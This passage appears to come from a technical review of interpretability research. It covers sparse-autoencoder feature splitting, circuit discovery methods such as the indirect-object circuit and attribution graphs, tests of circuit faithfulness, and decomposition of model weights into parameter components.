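In the middle dictionary, separate latents had taken over most of "ab", "ap" and "as", and each contained some of the general "a" direction. The largest dictionary had clean latents for both the general feature and the specific ones. However, the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest one. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents, which fits the arithmetic of the comma.

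### What the assumptions leave out

The theorem describes what follows if the hypothesis holds exactly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that atoms exist. Both of its main assumptions exclude realistic cases.

Exact sparsity excludes noise and vectors made of a few strong features plus many weak ones. The recovery principle also rests on the assumption that every input has exactly K active features, so a one-word text would have the same number of active features as a page of a novel.

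The richness condition excludes the coloured shapes. If "blue" and "square" are each either fully on or fully off, every blue square gives the same vector, and one "blue square" latent describes it perfectly. If blueness and squareness vary separately, so that some inputs have them in the ratio 1 to 1 and others 2 to 1, a single latent can't reproduce them all, so two are needed. The uniqueness theorem requires this kind of variation, and also requires that red and blue sometimes occur together and that dogs sometimes occur without pets. Peng and colleagues have a separate version of the recovery principle for a simple hierarchy, but many features of text may be closer to on-or-off, and some pairs never occur together.

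The choice of models also matters, because an embedding is a model's final output and no later layer uses it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

### When splitting is forced

An atom in this theory has one direction, and features such as the months seem to need at least two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that single directions must then multiply. Let d be the dimension of the feature, t the length of its vectors, k the number of latents that can be active at once and ε the largest error we will accept. If k is smaller than d, the number of directions N must satisfy

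N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

for some constant C. For a circle of radius 1 with one latent active at a time, eight evenly spaced directions leave errors of up to 0.38. Sixteen bring this down to 0.20 and 32 to 0.10. There is no natural place to stop, and a latent for "around July" isn't a part of the calendar in the way that hydrogen is a part of water. If k is at least d, a few fixed directions are enough, but a penalty on total activity still favours adding more.

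Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, point out that latents spent on a common curved feature aren't available for rare ones. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single curved feature used up most of the other latents. They don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. The problem went away when their artificial features varied in strength as well as position.

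Covering a circle with several directions could also explain why autoencoders trained from different seeds disagree. Eight directions spaced around a circle work just as well if they are all rotated by 10 degrees, so Bhalla and colleagues expect autoencoders to settle on different arrangements. Peng and colleagues reply that correlated atoms can also produce curves, much like Prieto and colleagues' ring of months. Peng and colleagues also found small sets of latents that trace out dates and colours.

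### Listing cases

Some researchers worry more generally that a dictionary may divide inputs into cases that the network itself doesn't separate. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by addition. A dictionary could instead have 144 latents, one for each pairing of a starting month with a number of months from 1 to 12. Each latent would have a perfect label, only one would be active at a time, and together they would predict every answer. But the model has no such list, and we would learn nothing from the 144 latents about weekdays or hours, for which it does the same addition. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every text in its training data.

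A list of cases can be useful. Software testers divide inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, and a researcher who knows that a model behaves consistently within each group has much less to check. Some knowledge may also be stored case by case, such as celebrities' birthdays, which nobody can calculate. The objection is to treating the cases as the parts the network computes with, because a description in terms of the wrong parts can fit all the known inputs and fail on new ones.

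Stability across sizes or seeds doesn't answer this objection, because two dictionaries shaped by the same data and penalty may list the same cases. Causal tests are necessary. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ran one on image models by ablating a latent, separately ablating its match from another seed, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, compared with none when one dictionary had random directions. Two latents can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image, so removing them has different effects. The best rule for predicting a pass from the vectors alone required decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, so the usual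 threshold of 0.7 seems too low.

Even a pair that passes shows only that two dictionaries match on an effect. The experiment on "short" showed more, because it separated the part of a latent that the model used for spelling from the rest of it.

### How far the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared different sets of latents. Peng and colleagues started from a small dictionary and looked for its latents in larger ones. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, which would make up only 2 per cent of a dictionary of 131,072. Paulo and Belrose compared whole dictionaries, including the rare latents. Both results could hold in the same model if it had a core of common features that appear in almost every run and many rare ones that depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found roughly this in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose also found that,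 with some exceptions, the most frequently active latents were those shared by all their runs.

The atomic theory also implies that small dictionaries are incomplete, so that finding doesn't contradict it. The "Einstein" latent could be a combination of several atomic features.

The remaining disagreement is about scale. Leask and colleagues think that simply training larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce canonical units. Peng and colleagues expect the molecules to split if the dictionary is large enough and has the right sparsity, but results from different seeds are a difficulty for this view. Allowing more active latents brought back the general "a" feature in one model but made dictionaries less reproducible in two others. In GPT-2, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share from 62 to 50 per cent, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend in Pythia.

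Peng and colleagues could answer that 80 is more than the true K for that layer of GPT-2. They may be right, but nobody knows K for any real layer, and without an independent estimate almost any failure could be blamed on the wrong sparsity. They mention a proposal to choose the sparsity at which the learned directions overlap least. If dictionaries trained that way on a residual stream agreed across seeds, and ablating matching latents had matching effects, the case that features are atomic would be much stronger. For now, there is good evidence that many common features are reproducible, but much less evidence that they are indivisible.

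## Circuits as the parts that carry out a task

A complete list of a model's features would not show how the model uses them. Two models could have the same direction for "Dallas" and the same direction for "Texas", while only one of them uses "Dallas" to work out "Texas". Researchers look for a circuit to explain a step like that.

### One definition, several kinds of node

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) give the usual formal definition of a circuit. They treat the model as a graph G = (N, E), where the nodes N are its parts and each edge in E is a direct causal path from one part to another. A circuit is a subgraph C = (N_C, E_C), with N_C ⊆ N and E_C ⊆ E. Researchers represent the task, which has no formal definition, by a set of example inputs with the right outputs, and they run the circuit on these examples after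 ablating everything outside it.

The parts of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, so almost every part has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, has more than 32,000 edges.

The definition doesn't specify what the nodes are. A typical small model has a few hundred nodes if they are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and a few hundred thousand if they are neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used the latents of sparse autoencoders instead, because heads and neurons are usually polysemantic. An autoencoder never reconstructs an activation vector perfectly, so they added an error node for the difference. The latents and the error then add up to the original vector, and the model's behaviour doesn't change.

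Marks and colleagues looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes, counting both latents and error nodes, accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma 2 2B, it took about 500 nodes and around 50,000 neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the latents, because each error node is a whole vector that nobody can interpret, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream badly damages the model. A circuit small enough to read also leaves a lot out. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have", they annotated 86 nodes in Pythia, which together recover about a fifth of the model's performance. Some of these nodes detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote a matching verb, while others detect the end of the clause and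 carry that information there.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit has attention heads as its nodes. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked backwards from this output and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. The main steps are these:

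1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already appeared.
2. At the last word, S-inhibition heads pick up this record and turn the next group's attention away from "John". (S stands for "subject".)
3. Name-mover heads, also at the last word, attend to the names in the sentence and copy whichever one they attend to. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

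In the middle step, the heads mostly pass along the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself, much as a pointer in a computer program gives the location of data.

When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, the model kept 87 per cent of the gap between its scores for "Mary" and "John". They also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" should make it choose "John" more often. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence repeating "John" had no such effect.

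However, two heads consistently lowered the right answer's score. When the researchers knocked out all the name-mover heads, the score gap fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs apply the same idea to learned features and a single prompt. They rely on transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a version whose latents can write to all later blocks, and substituted it for the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts.

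To study one prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale (2026)* explains, this local replacement model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that input. With the attention fixed, one latent s affects another latent t by a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

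Here a(s) is the activity of s on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the combined strength of the direct paths from s to t. The incoming edges of t add up to its input, so each edge shows how much an earlier latent contributed. A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. They tested the longer path in the real model by suppressing the Texas latents and activating the California latents they had found with a prompt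 about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

That is good evidence for the intermediate step. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat each graph as a hypothesis, because the replacement model may reach the same output by a different mechanism from the original model's. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. It would therefore miss the S-inhibition heads' effect on where other heads attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention as well.

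Neuronpedia hosts replications of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models (2026)* applies it to a model that processes images as well as text, though human experts still have to derive the final circuit from the graph.

### A label without a job

The argument for treating circuits as the unit is that a feature's role depends on what produces it and what it affects. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents respond to "Digital", each for a different case or context. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three promote the same later latents. In a sentence about cameras, they would presumably do something else. We can therefore label a latent as active on "digital" without knowing what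 it does in a given prompt.

Latents in the middle layers are often too abstract to label from example passages alone, so Ameisen and colleagues also look at what each one connects to. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections also predict whether it will steer the model. This fits theories that a representation's content depends on how it is used.

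Defenders of features can reply that a circuit needs nodes that already have content. Without labels, the arrows and numbers in the Dallas graph would still lead to "Austin", but they would not show whether the middle step is about Texas, the American South or places whose capital is Austin. *DifFRACT (2026)*, which builds attribution graphs for image generators, accepts that the graphs are useful only if their features correspond to meaningful concepts rather than arbitrary directions.

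In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found 12 neurons that mattered when a small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities, but no sign that they carried any information about the city in question. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But the neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, and swapping in their values from a question about a different capital barely changed the answer.

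However, the reply doesn't show that features come first. A graph's first and last nodes are the input and output tokens, so their meanings are fixed from outside, and this limits what the nodes in between can mean. A node that links Dallas to Austin could represent many things. If it also links Houston to Austin, and appears when the question is about the state's flag, "Texas" becomes the best description. So connections can help determine a node's content, but only when we look at many prompts. This makes it harder to treat a single circuit as the unit of meaning, because "Texas" gets its content from all the circuits it belongs to.

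Researchers also decide what counts as a single node. To make their graphs readable, Ameisen and colleagues manually group latents by their role on the prompt. One latent in their "Michael Jordan" group is more active on the word "synergy".

### Four tests

Researchers usually judge a circuit by two criteria, and Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue for two more.

- **Sufficiency:** the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model. If m is a measure of performance, M the whole model and ∅ the model with every node ablated, a common score is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)). It equals 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model.
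- **Necessity:** the model does worse without the circuit. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a random set of the same size and type. They subtract the accuracy without the circuit from the accuracy without the random set, and divide by the intact model's accuracy.
- **Consistency:** the same parts are important from one example of the task to the next.
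- **Specificity:** removing the circuit damages its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits would.

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of additions right. Accuracy falls to 75 per cent when some random parts are removed and to 30 per cent when the addition circuit is removed, so the circuit's necessity is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5. But if removing the circuit for answering science questions also lowers accuracy on addition to 30 per cent, we have learned very little about how the model adds. A part can be necessary for a task without carrying it out, just as a chess computer needs a power supply to play.

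Li and Subramani tested six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3 4B. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the most important 10 per cent of nodes as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They measured reuse as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They ran the analysis with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and again with neurons, using EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching every node without patching each one separately.

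| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific, but the neurons that mattered mostly changed from one example to the next.

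Some of this follows from the size of the nodes. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5 and 98.5 per cent). Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 blocks, so a circuit made of a tenth of these parts has about 23. The circuit for each task must therefore contain most of the model's blocks, and removing it would ruin performance on nearly any task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 blocks and three heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text.

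A model may use the same method each time even if it reuses few neurons. Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons were each active for particular sums, so 6 + 8 and 3 + 9 could use different neurons in the same algorithm. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits of latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

There were exceptions. Removing the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task had no effect on that task. The heads and blocks that belonged only to the addition circuit were specific to addition. Removing them reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks.

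The most worrying result is that the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Overlap was measured as the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, which gives a value between 0 and 1. With heads and blocks as nodes, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

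Li and Subramani consider the more favourable possibility that circuits overlap because models reuse general-purpose components. An earlier study found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78 per cent of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and interpreted this as a sign of a common algorithm. That may be right for those two tasks, but the circuits for addition and science questions also share most of their heads and blocks, and those tasks seem unlikely to share an algorithm.

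### When either of two neurons is enough

Circuits can differ for a reason that has nothing to do with faulty methods. In the earlier toy network, the neurons a₁ and a₂ were both 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, but only a₁ affected the verb. Suppose that both neurons do:

v = 4a₁ + 4a₂ − 2

As before, the network writes "chase" if v is positive. For a plural subject:

| Neurons kept | v | Verb |
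|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | chase |
| Only a₁ | 2 | chase |
| Only a₂ | 2 | chase |
| Neither | −2 | chases |

For a singular subject, v is always −2 and the verb is "chases". So a₁ and a₂ are each sufficient circuits, they share no nodes, and the network still works if either one alone is removed. Someone who looks for a single smallest sufficient circuit will find one of them, and which one may depend only on the order of the search.

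Wang and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they proposed a stricter test, completeness. The circuit C and the whole model M should perform similarly even after we remove the same nodes K from both. If F is the measure of performance, then

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every K inside C. Let F be v for a plural subject, and let C and K both be a₁. The circuit without a₁ is empty and scores −2, but the network without a₁ still scores 2, so the gap is 4 and the circuit fails. The pair of neurons passes. On this view, the circuit is the pair, even though half of it would do.

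The 26 heads give 67 million possible sets K, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues searched for sets that produced a large gap. The worst they found gave a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's 3.56 difference in score between the two names, so this well-known circuit is incomplete by their own test.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits that carry out the same task. Each time they found a circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, they found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, with only 96 edges in common. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. They found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5 and 11 per cent.

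This looks like the toy network again, except that removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. That is odd, because removing one circuit leaves most of the other in place. Either the 96 shared edges are especially important, or the remaining edges interfere with the surviving circuit. There is some evidence that shared edges matter. The circuits found in 20 searches had only 11 edges in common, yet those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

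Chen and colleagues reduced this circuit to three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head, and from the head to the output. The reduced circuit is right 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. If the edges worked as a simple chain, removing one should do as much harm as removing two. When the researchers treated sentences with different name orders as separate tasks, they also found good circuits without any of the three edges, and they conclude that no edge is indispensable.

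I think the three-edge circuit is better evidence that a circuit can be sufficient for a task without doing it the way the full model does. Its only head, head 7 in layer 10, is one of those that Wang and colleagues found lowering the score of the right answer in the intact GPT-2. The circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where this head attends, so the head probably attends to every word equally and lowers a name's score each time the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" would be lowered more, leaving "Mary", the right answer, with the higher score.

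Chen and colleagues attribute the large number of circuits to the way a transformer adds up contributions. There are 184,756 ways to pick 10 numbers out of 20, and many of these selections will have nearly the same total. A real model has thousands of edges to pick from, and the total doesn't have to be exact, because the answer is right as long as "Mary" outscores "John". This suggests that a more demanding task would leave less freedom in the choice of edges. With another search method, circuits overlapped by as little as 6 per cent when they only had to pick the right name, but by at least 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

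Yavuz found something similar with neurons in two-step questions. In one example, the correct answer is "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, and the intermediate step is "Simba", its hero. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer that answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For the Scar question, between four and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could also change it.

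Such alternatives were common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it had been confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the results. It makes sense that many different changes can alter a close decision. The experiment shows which changes are enough to alter an answer, but it doesn't show which neurons are enough to produce it.

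### Different circuits, same mechanism

Two circuits with different parts may do the same thing. In the toy network, a₁ and a₂ both detect a plural subject and both promote "chase", so it doesn't matter which one a circuit includes. It would matter if a₂ responded to whether the most recent noun, not the subject, was plural. Both neurons would be on for "cats chase dogs", but for "the keys to the cabinet" a₁ would be on and a₂ off. Comparing lists of parts can't separate these cases, so we have to test each circuit on inputs for which the mechanisms would give different results.

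Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits for a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model receives a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They built sequences from words of several frequencies, from rare to common, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The results suggest that the models copy rare and common words in much the same way, although the circuits for rare words were larger and had different edges. Circuits found with one kind of word also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions achieved at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance, and internal states from rare and common words were interchangeable.

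Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". A search has to pick among interchangeable edges, and small differences in the input can change which ones it picks. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. They didn't look for differences between features inside a head or block, so a special mechanism for rare words could still exist at that level.

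They also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides the problem. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected part, including those the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

The copying result doesn't automatically extend to other tasks. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. Of 136 pairs, only 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction, and 7 in neither. In one task, a model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. A circuit they found using questions about the first object mentioned scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

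One circuit can also contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of box questions and additions and searched for a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit made for addition alone, and 0.70 on boxes, slightly better than the 0.60 of a circuit made for boxes. The addition circuit scored below zero on boxes, so the two tasks don't share a mechanism. More than a quarter of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in both of the separate circuits, but most of the rest came from only one. The mixed circuit was really two circuits, but this couldn't be seen from its high scores.

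## Components of the weights as units

Most of the circuits described so far connect neurons, attention heads or latents, which researchers have to choose before they can look for a circuit. Some researchers would rather start from the weights. They expect to find the parts of a network's computation there, because the weights carry out the computation and activations are its results. Goodfire, an interpretability company that does much of this work, compares activations to a model's thoughts, which don't immediately explain the computations behind them.

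### Patterns that the model ignores

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in the activation vectors, from features of the model, which its computations use. Suppose a model takes in two numbers and processes them independently, but the pairs in its data all happen to lie on a complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations, although nothing the model does depends on it.

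In another of their examples, a layer uses ten neurons to compute x² from x. The next layer reads only one direction, the weighted sum of the ten neurons that approximates x². Nine other directions are at right angles to it, and a method that uses only the activations has no basis for picking the right one. The next layer's weights show immediately which one it is. The direction would be much harder to find in a real model, where thousands of such computations may overlap in one layer.

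Commenters replied that researchers can check whether the model uses a direction by steering along it. This helps once there is a candidate to test, but steering along a direction that only overlaps with the right one will also have some effect. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their argument isn't conclusive, which is why they put "may" in the title.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting up the weights themselves. A network's parameter vector is a single list of all its weights. Their method looks for several vectors of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. No single neuron or layer contains the fact, but one parameter component could, because it can include weights from anywhere in the network. Removing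 that component should change the output only on inputs that require the fact.

### Splitting a two-by-two matrix

A weight matrix W turns an activation vector x into a new vector Wx. Here is a small one, with a semicolon between its rows, split into two pieces:

[2.2, −0.4; 0.4, 2.2] = [0.6, 0.8; 1.2, 1.6] + [1.6, −1.2; −0.8, 0.6]

Each piece has rank one, which means we can build it from two vectors, a read direction v and a write direction u. The entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. The piece takes the dot product of v with the input and multiplies u by the result. The first piece has v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (1, 2), and the second has v = (0.8, −0.6) and u = (2, −1).

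In the toy layer from the start of the report, "cats" was (3, 4) and "dogs" was (4, −3).

| Input | First piece writes | Second piece writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cats" | 5 × (1, 2) | 0 × (2, −1) | (5, 10) |
| "dogs" | 0 × (1, 2) | 5 × (2, −1) | (10, −5) |

If (1, 2) makes "purr" more likely and (2, −1) makes "bark" more likely, the matrix contains two simple rules that we couldn't have guessed from its four numbers. When the input is "cats", removing all or half of the second piece doesn't change the output, but removing any of the four original weights does.

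The weights alone don't favour this split. We could also divide the matrix by columns:

[2.2, −0.4; 0.4, 2.2] = [2.2, 0; 0.4, 0] + [0, −0.4; 0, 2.2]

These pieces also have rank one and add up to W, but each word now requires both pieces. The first split is better only because of the inputs the network happens to receive.

### Four requirements

For a real network, the pieces have to be learned. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this as follows:

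1. Write each weight matrix as W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ, where Δ is whatever the pieces leave over. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.
2. Train a second network to predict the causal importance g_c of every piece at every token position. It should be 1 if the model needs the piece there and 0 if the piece can go.
3. Multiply each piece by m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c, where r_c is a number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. Δ always counts as removable.
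4. Run the model with the altered weights and penalise any change in its output. Some of the values of r_c are random, and others come from an adversarial search for the values that do the most damage.
5. Penalise high importance, so that the second network marks as few pieces as possible as needed.

The aim is to meet four requirements.

- **Faithful sum:** the pieces add up to the original weights, with Δ as small as possible.
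- **Minimality:** few pieces matter on any one input.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the pieces that matter give the right output alongside any selection of the others.
- **Simplicity:** each piece does as little as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as a single piece.

Removing any selection of the unimportant components must leave the model's output intact, because a test that always removed all of them together would accept a look-up table. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with one made-up component for every text in the training data. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text and counts as unimportant on every other text, and one more component makes them all add up to the model's weights. This decomposition would pass that test, but it fails when some of the unimportant components are left in, because they interfere. The requirement also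 rules out two components that cancel each other out, which could be removed together but not separately.

A piece can be rank one without being simple. In the toy layer, "chase" was (−4, 3), which scores −5 on the second piece's read direction, so the piece writes (−10, 5), which might have nothing to do with barking. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of real pieces with two unrelated functions, one for strongly positive scores and one for strongly negative ones. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than a piece's frequency of use, so one piece that matters half the time incurs a larger penalty than two pieces combined that each matter a quarter of the time.

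The method took a little over a year to develop. In their first version, Braun and colleagues used components as large as the whole network and had to guess how many an input would use. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced the rank-one components, the learned importances and the random removals, but still worked only with toy models. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to transformers and found components in GPT-2 small for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". The 2026 version added the adversarial search because, with random removals alone, removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components still made the output worse than random.

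### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices, all except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 ended up live, meaning they mattered at least occasionally. On average, 205 were in use at each token position.

They then repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many pieces available. The number of live pieces, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all the latents they were given, and split features as their dictionaries grew. This is good evidence that the number of pieces isn't just the researchers' choice, but it doesn't show that the pieces are the same each time. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the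 model again from a different random seed, the best matches between pieces had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 (cited in Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*).

A single piece can span several attention heads. A head sets how much one position attends to another by comparing a query computed at the first with a key computed at the second. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece, both in use on more than 96 per cent of tokens, together make the model attend to recent tokens. One head does this more than the others, and a researcher who took heads as units would call it the "previous-token head". But removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, so the pair of pieces seems to be a better unit for this behaviour than the head.

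A small circuit can be sufficient to produce a prediction and still mislead about how the full model makes it. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six components of its weights raises this to 0.895. These components form two routes, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other that "lost" often comes before a pronoun. But when an adversarial search chose which of the other components to put back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 components kept it at 0.443 under a similar search.

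The pieces can also be edited by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its write direction with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, which showed that they understood what the piece was for. They acknowledge that they picked an easy example, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects.

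### How much the pieces leave out

The unaltered sum of the pieces, without Δ, predicts text about as well as the model did after 82 per cent of its training. With random removals, this drops to 27 per cent, and with only the important pieces, to between 8 and 12 per cent. A language model learns most of what it knows early in training, so these figures understate how much of its ability is preserved. For comparison, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder gave 10 per cent. Still, the pieces counted as unimportant clearly contribute to the model's predictions.

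Longer adversarial searches find more damaging removals. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes, to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, by which point the output was ruined. The decomposition therefore meets the third requirement only when the adversarial search is short.

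They don't think it should withstand every attack. In superposition, each unused piece adds a little interference, and these errors normally cancel out. An adversary could keep all the pieces whose errors point in the same direction and remove the rest. To make this harder, they require the adversary to remove the same pieces for every text in a batch, but they have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. This matters for the search for units because, if an explanation of one sentence breaks down when we restore the pieces needed for another, we can't combine the two into an account of the model.

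A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that the method would also have trouble separating circuits that a model uses on every token, because it relies on finding inputs where one circuit is needed and another isn't.

### Targeted and activation-grounded versions

Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts of a model that handle chosen inputs, and leave everything else in Δ. They applied this to the same four-layer model, using code in CSS, a language for styling web pages, and got 1,638 pieces with about 7 per cent of the computation. A model made of these pieces alone behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on code in other languages and on English.

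Vigouroux and Sharkey's best evidence comes from a larger model with 12 layers, which had memorised the common Python lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They took two pairs of pieces specific to these lines and swapped their write directions, leaving the read directions alone. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions elsewhere hardly changed. The pieces were not trained to survive such a swap, so it is a fair test of whether they read one thing and write another. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, and if a model stores something in several places, the method may find only one of them.

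In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) object that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, as with the columns above, and they use activations to choose among these splits. They train an activation dictionary together with a set of weight pieces, each of which is active only when its matching latent is active. The pieces have to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than that of the whole model, which makes training easier in deep networks.

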